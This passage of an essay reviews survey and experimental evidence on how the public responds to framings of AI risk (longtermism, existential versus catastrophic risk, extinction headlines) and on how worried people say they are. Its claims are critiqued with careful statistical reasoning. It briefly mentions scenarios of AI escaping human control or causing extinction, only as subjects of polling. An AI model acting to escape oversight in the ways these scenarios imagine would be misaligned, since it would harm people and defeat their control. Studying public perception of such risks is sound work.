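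People may also care about the far future but doubt that anyone can influence it. *Longtermism summary*, by DM, describes a small pilot in which Rethink Priorities measured this doubt separately from the belief that people alive now matter more. Someone with this doubt would agree, for instance, that trying to change anything so far ahead wastes resources. Both attitudes helped predict whether people preferred the government to spend on present needs or on the future. If this doubt is why people dislike longtermism, explaining what can be done would work better than arguing that future people count.

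The same pilot asked people how far they agreed with two short arguments. One was that our first priority should be people who are suffering today, and on average people agreed with it. The other was that influencing how well the future goes, thousands or millions of years from now, is "much more important than anything else". This is strong longtermism, a much bolder claim than the description in the later studies, but answers still centred on the midpoint of the scale. DM suspects that people were unsure what to make of the argument rather than opposed to it. The sample was too small for the exact averages to be reliable.

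The pilot's measure of longtermist preferences would mislead anyone who used it to compare framings of AI risk. People had to choose between spending on "helping people today" and spending on "threats that may destroy humanity". But such threats also endanger people alive today, and someone could choose the second option purely for their own children's sake. That choice would count as longtermist, even though Nanda and Alexander thought people could have this concern without longtermism.

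### "Existential" or "global catastrophic"

One comparison in the study of names is better controlled than any involving longtermism. Existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction had the same description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. For people who saw names and descriptions together, Rethink Priorities randomly gave this description one name or the other to avoid showing it twice. Any difference beyond chance in how much people liked it would have to come from the name.

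Rethink Priorities charted the ratings but drew no conclusion about this pair in its text. The group that saw names with descriptions had 710 people, so at most about 355 saw each label, and probably fewer, because each person rated only five items. Even with 355 people per label, the smallest true difference the study would usually detect is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the word "existential" could put some people off without the study showing it clearly.

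The pilots generally support organisations' switch from talking about longtermism to talking about global catastrophic risks, because people liked that name alone, its description, and the two together. But much of the appeal may come from the list of dangers, so an organisation that called its work existential risk reduction and gave the same list might do just as well.

### AI risk with and without extinction

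Only one of the three pilots compared different descriptions of AI risk. About 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and said how much they liked "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area". Rethink Priorities wrote a moderate and a more controversial description of each cause, and each participant saw one of the two at random, so about 700 people saw each. The moderate description of AI risk was the sentence about research and regulation that the British participants later rated. The more controversial one was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

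People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. They liked them much less for factory farming and for digital sentience, the idea that AI systems might have experiences that matter, but there seemed to be no difference for climate change or pandemics. Rethink Priorities lists AI risk in neither group, which suggests that mentioning extinction reduced support somewhat, but less than calling for an end to factory farming did.

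People liked the controversial pandemic version, which said that pandemics "could threaten the destruction of humanity", as much as a version about strengthening health systems, so mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggests that such a warning no longer sounds alarmist after Covid. If that is right, an extinction framing of AI may do better as people come to find the danger more believable, and results from 2024 may already understate how well it does.

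Even a clear difference in responses to the two AI descriptions would be hard to interpret, because they differ in more than whether they mention extinction. The moderate one offers research and regulation as a solution, while the extinction one offers only "working to prevent" threats and calls those threats "possible", which may make them seem speculative. Testing the effect of the word "extinction" would require two sentences that are otherwise the same, such as one about regulation to prevent accidents and one about regulation to prevent extinction. Neither description mentioned future generations or harms already under way, so the pilot's results can't be used to rank the three framings.

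All eight causes appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans, with the widest gap on climate change. An audience's politics can therefore change how much it likes a message, whatever the wording. In the two studies that included longtermism, younger people liked it more than older people did, though they still liked it less than the alternatives.

### The earlier tests

Earlier tests by Rethink Priorities seemed to conflict with these results. In a 2022 reply under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill said the educated general public had reacted similarly well to longtermism and existential risk, and less well to AI risk. Two years later, longtermism ranked last and AI safety was at the top.

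What people had read explains part of the contradiction. MacAskill quoted the three messages that did best. One used Covid to argue for preparing for risks to "humanity's long-term future". Another warned that our children or grandchildren could well face a serious threat. The third said that we should ensure a good future for our children's children and their children. None of them used the word "longtermism" or went beyond a few generations, except perhaps in the general phrase "long-term future". Two of the three were as much about danger as about the future. People can like a message about their grandchildren and still have no interest in a moral view about the next thousand years.

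The weak result for AI came from asking people how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, not from testing a message. AI came last, though MacAskill did not think this told us very much. The later question was whether people like the idea of making AI safe, which they can do while thinking that pandemics deserve more of the government's attention. AI had also become far more familiar by then, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after MacAskill wrote his reply. Either the different question or this greater familiarity could explain why AI did better.

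The two sets of tests agree on one point. In the earlier tests, the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" both did a fair amount better than "existential risk". The result for "long-term risk" counts against concluding from the 2024 pilots that people dislike all talk of the long term.

Rethink Priorities never published the earlier tests. *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc* lists them among the organisation's private commissions, which make up more than 80% of the survey team's projects. MacAskill's summary is public, but it gives only three winning messages, without sample sizes, scores or the losing messages, so we can't tell whether the winners were far ahead of a plain message about extinction or level with it. People outside the organisations that paid for the work see only the results that someone chose to share, and these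 may not be typical.

Rethink Priorities also distinguishes between labels and arguments. Its pilots examined only names and descriptions, so it warns that they do not show that catastrophic-risk arguments would always be received better than longtermist ones. Moss thinks some arguments against short-term thinking would probably succeed, but he doubts that "anti-shorttermist" would be a good name for a movement.

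### Could people have guessed?

To test whether results like these seem obvious only in hindsight, Rethink Priorities opened six questions on Manifold, where people bet play money on what will happen. It already had the answers, and it asked only about comparisons with a statistically significant difference. The table shows which answer the market favoured for each question, and with what probability.

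| Question | Market's favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do British people like effective giving or AI safety more? | Effective giving, 72% | AI safety |
| Do they like effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction more? | Effective altruism, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Do they like effective giving or pandemic preparedness more? | Effective giving, 62% | Pandemic preparedness |
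| Would more of them like to learn about AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness, 67% | AI safety |
| Do Americans like the name "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" more? | Global catastrophic risk reduction, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Do they like the name "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" more? | Existential risk reduction, 70% | Existential risk reduction |

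The markets' favourites won on two of the six questions. The most confident forecast, in *Would UK respondents like "effective giving" or "AI safety" more?*, was wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate, about four favourites should have won. Treating the questions as independent, two or fewer would have won about 9% of the time, so the result could still be bad luck. The questions weren't really independent, though, because three of the four errors were much the same. Traders expected the British public to prefer charity and altruism to work on catastrophic risks, but the public preferred the work on risks.

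The traders foresaw that people would like "longtermism" less than "existential risk reduction", but they underestimated how much people would like AI safety. Someone involved in the 2022 dispute might well have made the same mistake, because MacAskill reported then, with Twitter in mind, that many people hated the idea of AI risk. People who post about AI on Twitter are a poor guide to how the public will rate a sentence about safety.

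### Later studies

Rethink Priorities has since tested a different phrase more carefully. In *Framing EA*, Prasad and Moss (2025) had 1,453 American adults rate possible slogans and descriptions for effective altruism's website. Slogans containing "do good better" or "doing good better" consistently did worse than others. Since the slogans also differed in other ways, they ran a second survey with 1,006 people and two matched pairs. One pair was "A framework for doing the most good" and "A framework for doing good better". People were considerably less interested in the "doing good better" version of each pair and less inclined to support it. *Doing Good Better* is the title of MacAskill's first book, so even an experienced advocate can choose a phrase that does worse than a close alternative.

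Rethink Priorities has not published a similar test of longtermism, in which a sentence about AI changes only in whether it mentions future generations. In its 2024 report, it promised to use participants' written comments to explore why they had reacted as they did. The comments could show whether "longtermism" sounded like an ideology, or whether a thousand years seemed too far away to matter. In March 2025 Moss wrote that a post on the comments was in draft, but his later updates on the project describe other studies and don't mention it.

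Moss has also said that Rethink Priorities is working on a study that compares effective altruism and AI as ways of introducing people to the work, and looks at who each one recruits. That would go beyond measuring what people like, but it still wouldn't compare extinction with future generations as reasons to care about AI.

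## How worried people say they are

Someone can like the phrase "AI safety" without worrying about AI, so pollsters also ask about worry directly. The share of Americans who seemed worried in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 6% to 85%, depending on the question. Some of this range comes from the different dangers pollsters asked about, but much of it comes from how they asked.

### Agreeing with a statement

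In 2023 Rethink Priorities showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and they didn't have to bring up AI or extinction themselves.

People who disagreed weren't necessarily unworried, either. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 1,101 new participants responded to the same sentence and explained their answers. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. The most common theme, in 36% of their comments, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 9% said AI would stay under human control, and 3% brought up science fiction.

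If 23% of the 342 rejected the idea of extinction, that is about 80 people, or 7% of all participants. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted only what people wrote, and some who put climate change first may also have thought extinction by AI absurd. The sample wasn't weighted to match the population, so 7% is not a national estimate. Still, many more people disagreed with the sentence than openly denied the danger.

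The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was part of the problem. One participant wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", though someone who thinks this could still want strict rules for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but says its data can't show whether they make people less worried about AI itself.

The 22% who said "not yet" mostly treated this as a complete answer, as though a danger that doesn't exist today needs no preparation. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. This objection depends on what AI can do, so it is probably less persuasive now than it was in 2023. The comments may not show what would change people's minds. People often find reasons for an opinion after they have formed it, so they may still disagree after their stated objection has been answered.

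### Naming the danger unprompted

Far fewer people mention AI without being prompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% would name AI. A 2023 YouGov poll of Britons asked a similar question but let people choose up to three causes from a list.

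| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while those in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen about two, which should make the percentages in the first column higher. Nuclear weapons are an exception, partly because many people just wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. AI is also an exception, but that doesn't explain why nearly twice as many people chose it from a list as thought of it themselves.

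Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list reassures them. If people haven't thought of the danger, a campaigner may worry some of them just by telling them about it, but if they are embarrassed, it may help more to show that respectable people share the worry.

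Respondents could also name only three causes, so AI could be many people's fourth choice. The question doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, either. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The 9% therefore measures how readily AI came to mind in Britain in 2024, and more people may well think of it now.

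### Believing it and ranking it

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted in May and June 2026. In the survey, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed both thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

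About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have done little to make it a political priority. Coleman and colleagues found something similar for extinction in general.

The title's "don't care" goes too far, though. A voter can worry deeply about AI and still name the cost of living and health care as top issues, perhaps because she expects politicians to deal with those. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

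In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI similarly low, as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and several others.

Trippenbach and colleagues call this ranking unprompted, but people probably didn't think of the problems themselves. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to worsen almost everything"), a Swedish follow-up produced with Seismic, asked people how big a problem they thought each issue on a list was. If the 2025 survey used the same question, "unprompted" means only that nobody had first told people why AI might be a problem.

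Both surveys also asked how AI would affect the other issues. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that people expected AI to make almost everything they cared about worse. The 2,013 Swedes surveyed in March 2026 were more negative. The share who thought AI would worsen unemployment over the next five years was about 30 percentage points larger than the share who thought AI would reduce it. A person who expects AI to take her job can therefore rank unemployment high and AI low, and a list that treats them as separate problems will make her look unconcerned about AI.

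By 2026, AI no longer ranked low in every survey. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) reports a June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, published in October, people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

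The difference between the Public First and Seismic figures does not show that concern soared in a year. Public First asked about the next five years, in a different set of countries, while the Swedish follow-up asked about problems today. AI is the sort of issue that ranks higher when people look ahead. The 6% in The Argument's survey dates from about the same time as Public First's "just over a third", but an issue is less likely to be one of the two a voter lists than to be among someone's top concerns for the future. Whether the public ranks AI low now depends on the question. Neither of the newer rankings asked about extinction.

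### Rating harms one at a time

Some surveys ask people to rate each harm separately rather than choose between them. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job loss, according to Travis M. in *What concerns people about AI?* Superintelligence ranked 13th.

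People seem to worry most about propagandists, scammers or governments using AI against them. The ranking doesn't prove that near-term harms worry people more than extinction does, because low-quality AI content and relationships with chatbots, both already common, came 14th and 15th, below superintelligence. The average for every harm except the suffering of AI systems was above 2, or "somewhat concerned", and many neighbouring items were too close together to rank reliably.

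The superintelligence item wasn't quite about extinction either. Its short definition called superintelligence a "hypothetical scenario" in which AI far surpasses humans and may shape civilisation in harmful ways. Only the half of participants who saw longer descriptions read that it could end all life on earth. The word "hypothetical" is unlikely to alarm people, and it didn't appear in any of the definitions of the top three harms.

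Wording may also explain why Clearer Thinking's study and Seismic's disagree about relationships. In Seismic's survey, slightly more people were concerned about AI replacing human relationships (60%) than about mass unemployment (57%). In Clearer Thinking's, jobs ranked 11 places above relationships. The Clearer Thinking item described bonds with AI companions, which respondents may see as a problem only for other people, whereas anyone could lose human relationships. Seismic also surveyed five countries rather than one. A campaigner choosing between these two near-term harms could find support for either in these surveys.

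The question "How concerned are you?" combines at least two judgements: how likely something is and how bad it would be. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues measured these separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In October 2023 they showed 18 scenarios, from biased hiring to human extinction, to 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers. Participants used one slider to rate how likely each scenario was within "the next decade or two" and another to rate its impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

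Both groups thought the existential scenarios (a dystopia run by AI, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction) much less likely than the others but more damaging. Overall, voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than researchers did. This comparison between the groups is less reliable than the pattern within each group, because only 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers the team invited took part, and those who did may have had unusual views.

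Two people can give the same score for concern about extinction for opposite reasons. One may think it unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance is worrying, while the other thinks it fairly likely but tries not to dwell on it. Most voters in 2023 doubted that extinction was likely, which is another reason for an extinction message to explain how AI could kill people.

### Extinction and everyday harm in the same survey

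Comparing answers within one survey avoids differences in date and sample, but not in wording. One of the most recent surveys to ask about both kinds of harm is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

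An undated YouGov survey of Americans seems to show the opposite. It found that 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy. The extinction figure is more than 40 points below the everyday figures in this survey, but 20 points above the everyday figure in the first.

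The 73% and 41% figures are also hard to reconcile. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. The broader question should have produced the higher figure, but it produced a much lower one. The surveys' dates may explain part of the difference, since concern has been rising, and the wording probably explains the rest. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially threaten" survival without being concerned that it "will cause" the end of the human race.

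Quinnipiac's question about daily life is also stricter because respondents have to weigh harm against good. Someone who worries a great deal about scams may still find AI useful on balance. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't show that Americans worry more about extinction than about everyday harm. A fair comparison would use the same stem and answer options for both questions, as YouGov did, and would name AI in both.

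Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers to humanity concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A person could use AI to start a pandemic, so the question doesn't separate near-term harm from extinction. The result suggests that an extinction message about misuse would start with a more receptive audience than one about AI acting on its own.

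News headlines can also change the meaning of a poll question. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what appears to be the same poll as finding that 63% "fear" the end of humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) attributes its poll to Politico. Calling a risk moderate is a judgement of probability, which people can make without being afraid.

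### What has risen since 2023

Repeated questions give better evidence of change because the wording stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned in 2023, but three years later they were less concerned by 17 points. In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between politics and overall concern, and wrote that concern about AI had not been politicised "yet". Either the divide opened quickly or his smaller study, which asked different questions, missed it. In any case, a message test from 2023 may have had a different audience from one run today, even if both samples perfectly represented Americans.

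Worries about different harms can move in different directions. An earlier YouGov article reported that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025, while fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. In August 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described rising concern about AI among young adults, including concern about jobs.

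The September 2026 polls were taken during a burst of public warnings, including some about rogue AI agents, so they may have caught a temporary peak in worry. But Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life had hardly changed since March, which suggests that the warnings did not make people gloomier about every aspect of AI.

### Did concern about losing control collapse?

Two accounts of Seismic's research seem to contradict each other. According to a forum post, Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and colleagues write that such concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. Three years of warnings about AI takeover may have backfired if the first account is right, but they made little difference if the second is.

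Trippenbach and colleagues take the 60% from "various polls" and give two examples, a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own five-country survey from 2025. The figure doesn't come from one question asked repeatedly, and the two surveys covered different populations, so their similar percentages can't show that opinion stayed the same. Seismic's survey can't show a fall on its own either, because it took place only once, in June 2025. Showing a fall from 67% to 36% would require an earlier survey with the same question, the same answer options and a comparable sample.

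The answer options alone can produce a difference of about that size. In the summer of 2025, a survey asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about the loss of human oversight in the use of AI. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* gives a headline figure of 85%, which includes 27% who were only "somewhat concerned". The figure is 58% if only those who were very or extremely concerned are counted, and 31% if only the extremely concerned are. If one report gave the 58% and another the 31%, a reader comparing them could wrongly conclude that concern had fallen sharply.

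There is no good evidence that concern about losing control either collapsed or held steady, and the two claims may be about different questions. YouGov did repeat its question about extinction, and concern rose among liberals and stayed level among conservatives.

### Why the more worrying harm may not make the better message

A campaign to raise concern about AI in general may do better with a message about a harm that worries fewer people. Suppose that 80% of people worry about AI misinformation and 50% about extinction, and that average concern about AI is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A message about misinformation raises the average only to 61, because most readers already believe it. A message about extinction doesn't move many readers, but it alarms others who had never considered the risk, and the average rises to 65.

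Readers who find extinction far-fetched might just as easily decide that people who warn about AI are cranks, and the average might fall to 57. A poll showing 80% and 50% is compatible with both results, because it measures what people thought before they saw any message. Only a randomised experiment can show which result a message produces. This is why Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people as well as running a survey.

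In a small experiment within Clearer Thinking's study, participants saw either a one-sentence definition of each harm or the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference could have been due to chance. Travis M. concludes that describing the risks in more detail doesn't increase concern.

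That conclusion is too strong for a study with about 200 people in each group, which would usually detect only a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about one point, that threshold would be around 0.28 points, twice the difference observed. The experiment also varied the length of all 16 descriptions at once, so campaigners can't learn from it whether a longer account of superintelligence would have more effect than a longer account of scams.

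## Whether extinction messages raise concern or displace it

A warning that AI could end humanity might make people more worried about AI in general, or it might make near-term harms such as biased hiring software seem minor. The distraction hypothesis predicts that talk of existential risk lowers concern about near-term harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical version from Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told a newspaper in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". If she is right, a campaign about extinction takes some of the audience away from campaigns about bias, misinformation or jobs.

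### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. All participants came from Prolific, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not necessarily representative in other ways.

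Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with the opening lines of each story. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth, the control group, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

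Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1 they rated capability, or how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

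The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with reading nothing. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value is higher because it accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| Rating | Scale | Study | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
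| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Near-term harms: capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Near-term harms: likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Near-term harms: impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

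The extinction headlines made people modestly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step and the rest staying where they were. On the ten-point scale, the rise was a smaller fraction of the range and could have been due to chance after accounting for the number of tests. Still, the result comes from a randomised experiment with thousands of people, who had read only a few lines of text.

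Six of the seven effects on near-term harms are also positive, whereas distraction would make them negative. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause near-term harm about two thirds as much as ratings of its capability to cause a catastrophe. Perhaps readers concluded that AI was powerful or badly run and applied that conclusion to everything it might do.

Another possibility is that reading any news about AI has this effect, since the control group had read none. A better control group would read something about AI that leaves out extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts that included such a group. Some participants read one of three well-known warnings about AI or other technologies, while others read a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentions neither existential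 risk nor human-level AI.

### How much distraction could there be?

The only decrease in the table, from Study 2, is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. People who had read the extinction headlines thought near-term harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of 10. This might be a contrast effect, in which harms like misinformation seem minor compared with human extinction. But Study 3 didn't replicate the result, and its estimate was slightly positive.

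That doesn't rule out distraction, because Study 3 could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points. Its estimate is 0.11, and a p-value of 0.45 means that this is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The standard error is therefore 0.11/0.755, or about 0.146. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about −0.2 to +0.4.

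Study 3 thus largely rules out an average fall of more than about 0.2 points, or roughly 2% of the scale's range. The average would fall by that much if one reader in ten lowered their rating by two points and nobody else changed theirs. If one reader in four had done so, the average would have fallen by 0.5 points, well outside the interval. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, a fall of 0.2 would be a Cohen's *d* of 0.1, or a probability of superiority of about 53%.

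However, looking only at Study 3 would be a mistake. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times if the headlines had the same effect in both studies. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about near-term harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The fall was also the most striking near-term result among many tests, and such results tend to exaggerate the true effect.

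Averaging the two studies, weighted by precision, gives a fall of 0.15 to 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of nearly 0.4 to about no change. This average is only a rough guide because the studies disagree. A small distraction effect on this rating remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The paper's title, which states that existential risk narratives "do not distract", therefore makes a stronger claim than the results support. In the article, Hoes and Gilardi report finding no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes describes the results fairly in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

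### What the experiments leave out

Across the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including belief in conspiracies, support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had changed nothing, three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Adjusting the p-values protects against such false positives.

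The adjustment makes it harder to detect harm as well as benefit, though. If Hoes and Gilardi had tested only whether extinction headlines reduce the perceived impact of near-term harms, Study 2 would have been clear evidence that they do. A fall that narrowly misses a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence that a message is safe. The better reason to doubt this fall is that a larger study did not replicate it.

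The impact ratings in Study 3 are also rather odd, because people rated existential and immediate risks about the same, although a catastrophe for humanity should matter far more than lost jobs. Some participants may have rated the catastrophe lower because they didn't believe it would happen, even though they were asked to suppose it did. By contrast, the registered voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated existential scenarios as less likely but more damaging.

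Hoes and Gilardi's other main conclusion is that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, and more likely to cause it, than they did for extinction. But they weren't asked how worried they were, and they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk similarly. Their lower ratings for extinction may reflect doubt that AI will cause it more than indifference to it.

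These ratings also didn't require respondents to choose between risks. Someone can rate both bias and extinction 8 out of 10 but have only one evening a month for politics. A message about extinction could change which issue they spend that evening on without changing either rating. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, but they based their main test of distraction on the separate ratings, so that test could miss such a change.

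The participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas people who follow the news see warnings for months. A drop in concern too small to detect after one reading might add up over that time, or it might disappear by the next day. The studies also date from the first half of 2024. Since then, worry about AI ending humanity has grown among American liberals but not among conservatives.

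Even if extinction headlines don't reduce concern about near-term harms, headlines about biased software might still make extinction seem far-fetched. Campaigners who hope to start with a familiar harm and move on to extinction would need to test that separately.

### Why some studies report much larger rises

An average rise of a quarter of a point looks small beside the results of some other studies. In a pilot by Noah Wilson that took participants about three minutes on average, including the time to answer the questions, 79% reported more concern about catastrophic risks from AI. At a Harvard book event, 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk within about an hour. Longer texts and talks may well be more persuasive than headlines, but neither study had a control group, and both used questions that make it easy to find large effects.

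At the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers attendees gave on their phones before and after the event. The main question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

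Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same band. Of the 15 who said they had known only a little about the arguments, 9 moved up and none moved down. Of the 10 self-described experts, none moved up and 2 moved down.

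Kestin and Soares compare the hypothesis that people tended to move up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down, and calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely under the first. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the shift, but the calculation doesn't show why people moved.

One reason could be a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The audience had just spent an hour with an author arguing that AI could kill everyone, and then saw the same questions again. Some may have wanted to be polite or to seem attentive. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure, as Kestin and Soares point out, but don't remove it. Thinking about the question for an hour could also change people's answers, whatever the speaker said.

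The audience was also self-selected. People chose to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their views were already unusual. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, and 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Because the study compares the same people's answers before and after the talk, self-selection can't by itself produce a rise. But a talk that moves people who chose to hear it may have no effect on people who would never attend, or may annoy them.

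People also chose whether to stay and answer the second survey, and another 40 answered only the first. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the share moving up would fall from 33% to 22%, and if some left because they found the talk unconvincing, the result would be less favourable still. The apparent success with newcomers is also less certain because attendees reported how much they had known beforehand only after the event. An hour with an expert can make people realise how little they knew, and those who had just changed their minds may have been especially likely to say they had known little.

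For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them his own friends and family, one of four short texts. One described experts' concerns, one explained how an AI might take its goals literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. He then asked whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks.

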